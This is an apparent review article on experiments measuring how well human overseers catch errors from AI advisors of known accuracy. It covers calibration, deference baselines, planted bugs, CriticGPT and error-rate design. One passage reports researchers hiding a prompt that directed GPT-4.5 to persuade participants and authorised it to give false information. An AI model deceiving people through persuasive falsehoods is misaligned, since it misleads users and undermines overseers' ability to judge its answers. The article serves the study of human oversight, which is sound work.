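# Testing human overseers with AI advisors of known accuracy

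## Why researchers give people an AI advisor whose errors are known

Experiments with AI advisors of known accuracy measure how well people can tell when an AI system is wrong. A participant sees an AI system's answer to a question, or a piece of its work, and decides whether to accept it. The researchers already know whether it is right, because they planted the errors or have the correct answers, so they can check the participant's decision. Psychologists were running such studies on automated control and warning systems by the 1990s. AI safety researchers adopted the design later, because much of the training and checking of AI systems depends on people judging their output correctly.

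The overseer is the person who decides, and the advisor is the AI system whose answers the overseer sees. Researchers score both against the correct answers, called the ground truth. Real overseers do many jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, includes people trained to take control away from an AI, specialists in technical failures, and experts who evaluate single outputs. Most of the experiments have people evaluate single outputs.

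Suppose an AI system answers twenty medical questions correctly, and two people with no medical training approve all twenty answers. One checked every claim and the other read nothing, but their records are identical. Researchers could tell the careful overseer from the lucky one only if some answers were wrong and someone knew which ones. A doctor could identify the wrong medical answers, but nobody can do this when the AI knows more than anyone available to check it.

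Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, often with AI help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out that these supervisors may have plenty of tools, including the AI itself, but no easy way to confirm that a given decision was correct. They therefore propose experiments, called sandwiching, in which experts score the result at the end.

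An overseer's confidence in their work is a poor substitute for that score. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 of these tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Mean confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first of two rounds). The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of defects, since participants fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest. But someone who didn't know about the defects would usually have seen passing checks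 and a confident programmer, even when the code was wrong.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Reliance means acting on advice, whether or not one claims to trust it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine, for example, and still leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Both have done damage outside the laboratory. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

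One common explanation of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) traces the term to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who used it for people treating a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

Researchers use "calibration" in two senses. A person has calibrated confidence in their own decisions if, for example, about 80% of the answers they call 80% likely to be right are correct. Calibrated reliance means that how much a person relies on the advisor matches how good the advisor is. Lee and See use the second sense when they define calibration as the correspondence between someone's trust in automation and what the automation can do.

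An overseer can have calibrated confidence and still catch no errors. If an advisor is right 75% of the time, an overseer who accepts every answer with 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Accepting only three-quarters of the answers, to match the advisor's accuracy, is not enough either. If the overseer picks those at random on two-option questions and chooses the other option on the rest, the expected score is 62.5%, which is worse than accepting everything. The overseer has to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for trust that follows the machine's ability on a given function or at a given moment, which is what an overseer of single answers needs most.

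### Person alone, AI alone, person with AI

To find out whether an overseer added anything, researchers need to score the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on comparable questions. The comparison that matters for oversight is between the pair and the AI alone, which shows how much the person improved on the AI. Comparing the pair with the person alone shows how much the AI helped the person.

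Whether working with AI counts as a success can depend on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

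In one of those experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with help from an AI that got 73% right by itself. When the same researchers had people classify pictures of birds, again with an AI that was 73% accurate, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. The pooled results fit that explanation. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Someone overseeing an AI that knows more than they do is in the same position as the hotel-review readers. All of these experiments predate current AI systems, and the type of AI affected the results, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

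The AI-alone score is also the deference baseline, the score an overseer would get by always agreeing with the advisor. If the advisor is right 75% of the time, an overseer who always agrees scores 75% without doing any supervision. The table shows three imaginary overseers of such an advisor. Each answers 100 questions with two options, so rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

| Overseer | Wrong answers caught (of 25) | Right answers overturned (of 75) | Score |
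|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Checks, with mixed results | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| Checks well | 10 | 2 | 83 |

The overseer with mixed results ends up correct on 40% of the advisor's wrong answers, a catch rate of 40%, yet scores the same as someone who never looked. To beat that baseline, an overseer has to catch more wrong answers than they overturn right ones. An advisor with 75% accuracy gives three right answers for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than three times the rate at which the overseer overturns right answers. At 90% accuracy, it must be more than nine times that rate. As advisors improve, overturning even a small share of their right answers is enough to cancel out the errors caught.

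In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors even where their overall accuracy rose.

Real participants find it hard to beat the deference baseline, the score they would get by accepting every AI answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and knew only that it was mostly but not always correct. They then spent about twenty minutes researching each question online. Those given only the AI's answer got 74% right, and those who also received AI-written research guidance got 73%. Both scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but after some sixteen hours of checking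 per person, participants had done no better than if they had agreed with every answer.

Even a score above the baseline can mislead, because a person can reach it without examining any of the AI's arguments. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy in which people answer the questions they know and defer to the AI on the rest. If a person knows 30 out of 100 answers for certain and the AI is right on 75% of questions of every kind, this strategy yields about 82 correct answers, more than the AI alone and far more than the person alone. The gain over the AI alone disappears once the AI correctly answers every question the person can.

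Recchia and colleagues think this strategy explains part of an earlier success reported by Bowman and colleagues, whose participants scored higher on exam questions with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone. In the transcripts from that study, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the AI than those who answered incorrectly (4.52 against 5.60 on average). This is suggestive at most, since harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes.

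### Origins in automation research and AI safety

The method comes from research on people who operate automated machinery. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes the typical test, in which researchers manipulate how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it. In an early version by John Lee and Neville Moray, summarised by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after failures, though the researchers had expected trust to collapse and people to take over.

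Findings from these simulated plants call for some caution. Bonnie Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it did not harm the plant's output. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, from 2021, and records it as failed.

Dzindolet and colleagues report an experiment closer to today's designs. Participants saw about 200 slides of army training ground for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before they answered, they saw the verdict of a detection aid that the researchers had set to be right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Their error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so over-reliance was the more common error, whatever the aid's accuracy. In related studies, participants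 saw the verdict only after they had answered, and later chose whether to earn rewards on their own answers or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. The studies used different measures, but the results suggest that the timing of advice can push people towards relying on it too much or too little.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a study in which students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a monitoring aid. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They still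 responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68. A student who followed every prompt perfectly and did nothing else would have responded correctly to 88.

Skitka's students could have caught every error by reading a gauge. Someone who oversees an AI on questions beyond their own knowledge has no such check, and some of those questions may have no correct answer. Benk and Sokol object that research on calibrated trust assumes an oracle that can judge each answer right or wrong. In their example, a hiker asks an AI which path is shorter, receives a correct answer, follows it, and slips in a storm because the shorter path has no shelter. Scoring the advice only for accuracy would rate it as fully correct without showing what went wrong with the decision.

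In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that methods for training AI on human judgement depend on facts about human reasoning and bias that researchers can learn only through experiments with people. Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. They wanted to use debate on questions with no other source of truth, where no one can measure whether the judge chose correctly. They therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters knew but the judge did not. Because the AI of 2019 could not argue well enough in ordinary language, they proposed having people play the debaters.

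Irving and Askell had tried a small version of debate in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and one of them has to lie about it. They argue by marking rectangles on the image, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that cannot be false. The honest debater usually won in informal play. Irving and Askell distrusted this result because a judge could expose a human liar by quickly demanding many details, and an AI might not stumble in the same way. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question.

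Their requirements for a proper experiment include known answers, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts that the judge can check. The false answers must also be plausible, because an honest debater's win over an obvious falsehood shows nothing about the judge's ability.

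## Ways of making an advisor wrong on purpose

Irving and Askell asked for false answers plausible enough to test a judge, and researchers now produce them in several ways. Some researchers secretly instruct a working chatbot to give wrong answers. Others look for mistakes the model makes on its own, or insert errors into good work by hand. An overseer who catches one kind of error may miss another, so a catch rate measured on one kind may not hold for the others.

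### Steering a live chatbot

The most direct method is to give the chatbot an instruction, hidden from the participant, to answer wrongly. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, built GPT-4o into a survey of seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. When a participant asked about the puzzle on the screen, the model randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. It behaved as usual on everything else.

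This method lets the experimenter control individual answers. Some people get right advice on a puzzle and others get wrong advice on the same one, so the puzzle's difficulty can't explain why one group does worse. Participants still phrase their own questions and ask follow-ups. The mistakes are less natural for a model, because they are the ones people tend to make on these puzzles, so the bad advice may have confirmed what participants were already inclined to think. A model that wasn't steered might have made a stranger mistake, which people would have noticed more easily.

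A researcher can also assign the model a side to argue, which gives it a goal for the whole conversation. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They first tested the questions on 90 students, who got 47% right on average. In the main experiments, participants discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. In a hidden prompt, the researchers gave the model a position on each question, told it to persuade the participant as effectively as possible, and authorised it to give false information. By choosing the positions, they made the advisor right on all, half or none of the first four questions. The model chose its own arguments and could refer back to earlier conversations with the same person.

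Some false positions were hard to defend, and Jones and colleagues print a conversation in which the model struggled to keep its argument coherent. A participant may reject such advice because the argument is muddled, without knowing anything about the question. The instruction to persuade can also make the test too hard. An assistant that is simply mistaken doesn't usually try to persuade people, so these experiments measure the combined effect of error and deliberate persuasion.

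### Finding errors and making them

Researchers can get wrong advice without instructing the model to give it by choosing questions that the model gets wrong on its own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They reasoned that internet text would rarely mention such details. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

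These errors are genuine, and the model presents them with its natural fluency. But the experimenter can't choose the wrong answer, or pair one question with both good and bad advice from the same model. Questions that defeat a model may also be unusually hard for people, or unusual in some other way. The questions also go out of date. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A researcher can keep using the weaker model, but its mistakes may not resemble those of the systems that people will have to oversee.

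Inserting errors into good work gives much finer control. Someone changes one part of a correct answer or program, choosing the error's type, location and severity, and leaves the rest as the AI wrote it. Because the experimenter can describe the error beforehand, it is easy to score whether an overseer found it. However, the edit may leave traces, such as a comment that still describes what the code did before. The original may also contain errors that nobody planted, and an overseer who reports one can appear to have raised a false alarm.

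A program can make the changes instead of a person. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) describes mutation testing, a method of this kind that software testers have used since the 1970s. A tool applies fixed rules to working code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and produces many slightly altered copies, called mutants. The testers then count how many mutants their tests detect. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it produces only the types of error that someone wrote a rule for. Some changes also have no effect on what the program does. An overseer who approves one of these "equivalent mutants" is right, even though the experimenter's records list an error.

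### Scripts and hidden operators

In a scripted experiment, some or all of the AI's responses are written in advance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gave each participant three everyday decisions to make with a conversational assistant. One of the assistant's responses met all the requirements in the scenario, and the other two contained one planted mistake each. The software assembled these responses during the session from paragraphs that language models had written in advance, and showed them after a simulated processing delay. The wording is therefore typical of a language model, and the researchers know exactly what every participant could have read. However, a scripted assistant can't answer a question that the researchers didn't foresee. Participants who like to test an advisor by cross-examining it lose their main way of checking its advice, and may realise that the assistant isn't real.

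A hidden human operator can restore some of this flexibility, in a design called the Wizard of Oz. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) had 15 people use a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law. The participants knew that a general-purpose language model was answering them, but not that an observer could add to their prompts before they reached the model, sometimes to introduce flaws. The observers chose flaws in qualities that each participant had called important in a questionnaire, so the errors should have mattered to that person.

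This method makes the flaws less consistent. The observer rated how serious each flaw was before the participant saw the response, and based the rating on the intervention rather than on any measurement of the text the model then wrote. After 16 of 25 such interventions, the participant's trust score did not change. Participants may have missed the flaws, or the flaws may have been slight in the text they saw, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. For three interventions of various kinds, Ding and colleagues had no record of the added prompt and couldn't confirm what the observer had done.

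### When a wrong advisor gives the right answer

A live model that is supposed to be wrong sometimes gives the correct answer. This problem, known as leakage, makes overseers look better than they are. Suppose an advisor is meant to be wrong on 100 questions but gives the right answer on 10 of them, and the participants accept every answer. If the researchers score all 100 questions as if the advisor had been wrong, the 10 correct final answers count as catches, and the participants get a catch rate of 10% even though they caught no errors.

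Recchia and colleagues looked for leakage in an experiment where people talked to an older model, GPT-3.5. In 20 cases, the model had answered a question incorrectly when the researchers prepared their material, but it supported the correct answer in the live conversation and did not overtly contradict itself later. In 40 other cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer by probing it in different ways, or both.

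Whether a contradiction counts as leakage depends on what caused the error. GPT-3.5 had made these mistakes without being told to, so a participant who exposed one by asking questions had done what an overseer should do. If a hidden instruction caused the error, a contradiction may only mean that the model had returned to its usual answer. A system that was actually mistaken might not contradict itself.

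Researchers can find these failures with a manipulation check, which tests whether participants received the intended treatment. One way is to ask them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned the correct answer after every conversation. At the end, the researchers asked them how often the advisor had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 3.0 for the advisor that had been right on the first four questions, 4.6 for the one that had been right on half of them, and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong.

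It is reassuring if participants rate a good advisor and a bad one differently. If they rate them the same, either the errors never appeared or participants failed to notice them, which is what the experiment is meant to detect. Only the transcripts can show which happened. Even with the transcripts, it is unclear how to treat conversations in which the bad advisor revealed the right answer. Sharper questions may be more likely to draw that answer out of a model, so discarding these conversations could remove the work of the best overseers. Reporting results with and without them would at least show how much the findings depend on this choice.

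Live systems can also fail to respond, as happened with about 10% of requests to the chatbot in the first study by Marcoccia and colleagues. When they repeated the study, they instead showed anyone who asked for help one of three recorded wrong answers from the model.

### A fixed answer or a working assistant

Recordings solve the leakage problem, but Steven Shaw thinks they change what an experiment measures. Quoted in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), he argues that showing people an "AI-generated answer" differs from letting them decide "whether, when, and how to consult a live AI assistant". He wants researchers to offer a real assistant alongside the task and control only its accuracy on the item under study. They can then observe whether people open the chat, what they ask, and whether they follow the answer.

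In Shaw and Nave's first study, people with access to the assistant opened it on only slightly more than half of the puzzles. An experiment that printed the AI's answer under every puzzle could not have measured this choice. But people who trusted AI more also opened the assistant more often, so those who saw the wrong advice were not a random sample of the participants. The rate at which they followed it applies to people who chose to consult the assistant, and may overstate how readily everyone else would have followed it.

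Evidence on how much the format matters is mixed. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a fixed line stating the assistant's answer, for example that it was A. However, the fixed line gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether people responded to the exchange itself or just to hearing an argument. A paragraph of written argument would have been a fairer comparison. An advisor's good track record did not make the conversations more persuasive by a significantly larger amount than it did the fixed lines, which suggests that a script may be good enough for studying how people learn from feedback.

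Marcoccia and colleagues found that the format of the advice made little difference to how often people declined to answer. Participants declined 6% of the questions when they had a live chatbot, compared with 36% when they had no AI. With recorded advice, they declined 3%, compared with 44% without AI. Two later studies used only recordings. When no money was at stake, participants who could ask for advice declined 2% of the questions, and those who saw it automatically declined 1%. These were separate experiments with different participants, so the small differences mean little, but AI advice clearly reduced how often people declined, whether it was live or recorded, optional or automatic.

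Shaw's argument is strongest for everyday use, where people consult an assistant when they choose to. Someone whose job is to approve an AI's work sees the output regardless, so a fixed answer may be more realistic for testing them. The test would still need a live system if the job included questioning the AI about its work.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

A planted error is useful only if people who catch it would also catch the errors that AI systems make on their own. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) allows a direct comparison because it used both kinds of error. The paper describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family built to help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. CriticGPT read a question and an answer containing code, then wrote comments on the problems it found.

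For the first set of test material, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to introduce subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an AI critic on the edited code to check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. To check that the edits left no obvious traces, the team trained other models to tell edited code from unedited code, and small models struggled to do so.

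The second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. A contractor had noticed each one during ordinary rating work, given the answer a low score and pointed out the problem.

Contractors then wrote reviews of the code, some alone and some starting from CriticGPT's comments. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors compared these reviews with the AI's, without knowing who or what had written each one.

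On the inserted bugs, raters preferred the AI's reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time, and the AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs than people did. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time. People who started from CriticGPT's comments beat unaided people in 60% of comparisons on the natural bugs. Their reviews were more thorough than unaided people's and had fewer invented problems and quibbles than CriticGPT's.

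The AI had an advantage over people in both sets, but that advantage looked much larger with the inserted bugs. These were harder for people to find and more severe on average, and most of CriticGPT's training had used bugs of this kind. The natural bugs favored people, since a person had already caught every one of them. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and natural errors among the main limitations of their study.

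Neither set contained natural errors that people had overlooked, which matter most for oversight, though such errors were common. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without comments, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, a collection of bugs that people had noticed would not include errors like these.

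A smaller experiment in the same paper used automatic tests, rather than people, to find natural errors. The team generated many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and tested which ones worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to pick the working one, without running the code. The AI critic's comments gave no significant help, although it did very well on planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic, since they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The problems were also harder than those in the main study, so the source of the errors can't fully explain the difference in results.

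### What software testers learned about artificial faults

Software testers have argued for decades about whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. The case for using mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate changes, rests on two assumptions. The first, the "competent programmer hypothesis", is that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The second, the "coupling effect", is that tests which detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones.

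In 2014, René Just and colleagues found that test suites that are better at detecting mutants are also better at detecting real faults, even when they run the same amount of code. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews this and earlier studies, one of which concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. It also reports a dissenting result from Patterson and colleagues, who studied four techniques for deciding which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults in that setting. Mutants might be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are, which would change how well each technique appears to work.

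More recent papers raise doubts about particular types of fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as a valid substitute in many settings, but warns that the standard mutation rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faults in algorithms or data structures. For deep learning software, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says it is unclear how closely mutants resemble real faults. It adds that researchers still use mutants because real faults are hard to reproduce, and one team could reproduce only 52% of those it tried from curated collections.

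These findings may not transfer directly to human overseers. The competent programmer hypothesis is about people, and a language model can also misread the request or call a function that doesn't exist. A small change to a correct program resembles neither error. The software studies also evaluated automatic tests, which run the same way every time, whereas human reviewers get tired and check some places more closely than others.

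The idea of coupling applies here too, in that planted errors need not look exactly like natural ones as long as whoever does better on planted errors also does better on natural ones. Even this weaker condition can fail. The basic version of CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but its reviews could be less thorough than ChatGPT's on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its more cautious style and partly to less computing power in training. They also found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The full version, which searched through many possible reviews for the best one, was more thorough than ChatGPT on both inserted and natural bugs.

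## How often the advisor errs and what participants are told

Once researchers have a supply of wrong answers, they have to decide how many to mix in with the right ones. Copying an advisor that errs on one answer in twenty gives them few errors to study, but if the advisor errs half the time, participants have no good reason to rely on it. Consultancy experiments, in which an advisor argues for whichever answer the researchers assign, still often use a 50% error rate. Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants about the advisor and whether to reveal the correct answers during the experiment.

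### What a higher error rate buys

Suppose 200 people each answer 40 questions with an advisor's help. At a 5% error rate, the advisor gives 400 wrong answers, two to each person. At 50%, it gives 4,000, or 20 to each person. The higher rate provides ten times as many chances to see whether people catch an error, but it doesn't make the measured catch rate ten times as precise.

Precision improves only with the square root of the number of observations, so ten times the data would at best divide the error by about three. The gain is smaller still because one person's results resemble each other. Someone careful enough to catch one error is more likely to catch the next, so researchers learn less from testing the same person again than from testing someone new. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by a "design effect":

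design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong answers each person sees, and ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different wrong answers. If p is the catch rate and n the total number of wrong answers, the standard error, which indicates how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one, is:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n × design effect )

The table assumes a catch rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.1.

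| | 5% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per person | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong answers in total | 400 | 4,000 |
| Design effect | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Standard error of the catch rate | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Score from always agreeing | 95% | 50% |

Raising the rate of wrong answers from 5% to 50% gives ten times as much data on them but only halves the error in the estimate. Giving the same 200 people even more wrong answers would never bring that error below about 1.0 point, because the differences between people remain. A researcher who wanted to keep the 5% rate could get the same precision as at 50% by recruiting about 760 people instead of 200.

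The low rate has other drawbacks that the formula doesn't include. With two wrong answers each, about half of the participants would catch neither, so the researchers would learn very little about who is good at the job. If everyone saw the same two wrong answers, the catch rate might not apply to other errors. Researchers can avoid that problem by randomizing which answers are wrong for each person, as Shaw and Nave did.

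A high error rate gives participants more reason to check the advisor's answers. Suppose they answer 40 questions and earn ten cents for each correct answer. If the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, someone who always agrees can expect $3.80, and perfect checking would add only 20 cents. At a 50% error rate, always agreeing earns $2.00 and perfect checking doubles it. Always agreeing is also harder to beat at the lower rate, where an overseer who catches 30% of the wrong answers will still do worse than that if they overturn just 2% of the right ones. When participants accept nearly everything from a 95% accurate advisor, it is hard to know whether they are careless or have judged the odds correctly.

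### Rare errors are easier to miss

The advisor's error rate matters partly because it may affect the share of errors that people catch. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image, suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

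Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from other objects (sensitivity) did not reliably change. However, the amount of evidence people wanted before reporting a target (the criterion) rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect that made them more inclined to answer that nothing was there. The true shift may be smaller, since the biggest effects tended to come from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

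The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. Some image-sorting experiments without feedback found the reverse, with people starting to count doubtful cases as targets. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

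The effect may be weaker or stronger when people check an AI's answers to legal questions than when they look for guns in suitcases, since the tasks are not much alike. But if it carries over at all, a catch rate measured when the advisor errs 50% of the time will overstate the catch rate in a job where it errs 5% of the time, however small the standard error. Researchers can check this by running the same experiment at both error rates. With 200 people at each rate, as in the example above, the difference between the two catch rates would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the experiment would probably detect a true gap of eight points or more. The gap in Wolfe's experiment was 23 points.

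### Learning how reliable an advisor is

The error rate can also affect people through what they learn about the advisor. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

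Participants could then pay to use the tool on new diagrams, and they earned $0.50 each time it succeeded. For each diagram, they named the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and used the tool. The bid determined whether they bought a use but not the price, so they did best by bidding what they thought the attempt was worth.

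The mean bid fell only slightly as errors increased, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to stay as accurate as in the demonstration would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants now had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have bid less because they doubted their own skill. Such doubt could explain the low bids, but it less easily explains why participants bid only six cents more for a tool that had succeeded nine times out of ten than for one that had succeeded five times.

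Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures make a tool seem unpredictable. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, and the difference was not significant. People may have counted the errors without giving much weight to where they happened. An overseer needs to know where an AI tends to fail, but an average bid can't show whether participants became more selective about particular diagrams.

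People can learn to tell an advisor's right answers from its wrong ones if it gives a reliable sign. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then gave them an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. Participants judged whether the verdict was right and immediately learned the answer, repeating the task 50 times. Li and Steyvers set the AI's accuracy at 50% so that nobody could beat chance by always accepting or always rejecting. The numbers of dots were equal, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Someone who interpreted it perfectly would have judged 97% of the verdicts correctly.

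Each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence. In the "reversed" pattern, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. To explain how they learned, Li and Steyvers used a model in which a person turns the AI's reported confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

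log( v / (1 − v) ) = b + w × log( c / (1 − c) )

Here b measures a person's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly their estimate follows its reported confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the outcome. People began with a positive w, so they took high confidence as a good sign. Those with the reversed AI had to make w negative to succeed. In that group, 44% of participants were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Their average w ended close to zero, so they had stopped believing the confidence score but had not learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign.

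These conditions were nearly ideal for learning because half of the advisor's answers were wrong, participants learned the correct answer immediately, and a single number distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. At a 5% error rate, 50 trials would contain only two or three errors to learn from.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Researchers can also tell participants how accurate the advisor is. Some describe this vaguely, as Recchia and colleagues did with "correct most of the time", while others give a figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how long such a figure keeps influencing people once they have seen the advisor at work.

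In the main experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their own. Some read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read nothing about it. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases, a screen told participants their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

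Before this screen, people who had read a high figure switched to the model's prediction more often, and the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching. After the screen, it explained 1.4%. In two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues also varied the observed accuracy. People followed the model more if they had seen it do well, whatever figure they had read. When they had seen it score only 55%, reading 90% rather than 60% no longer made a significant difference, although reading 90% rather than 50% still had an effect.

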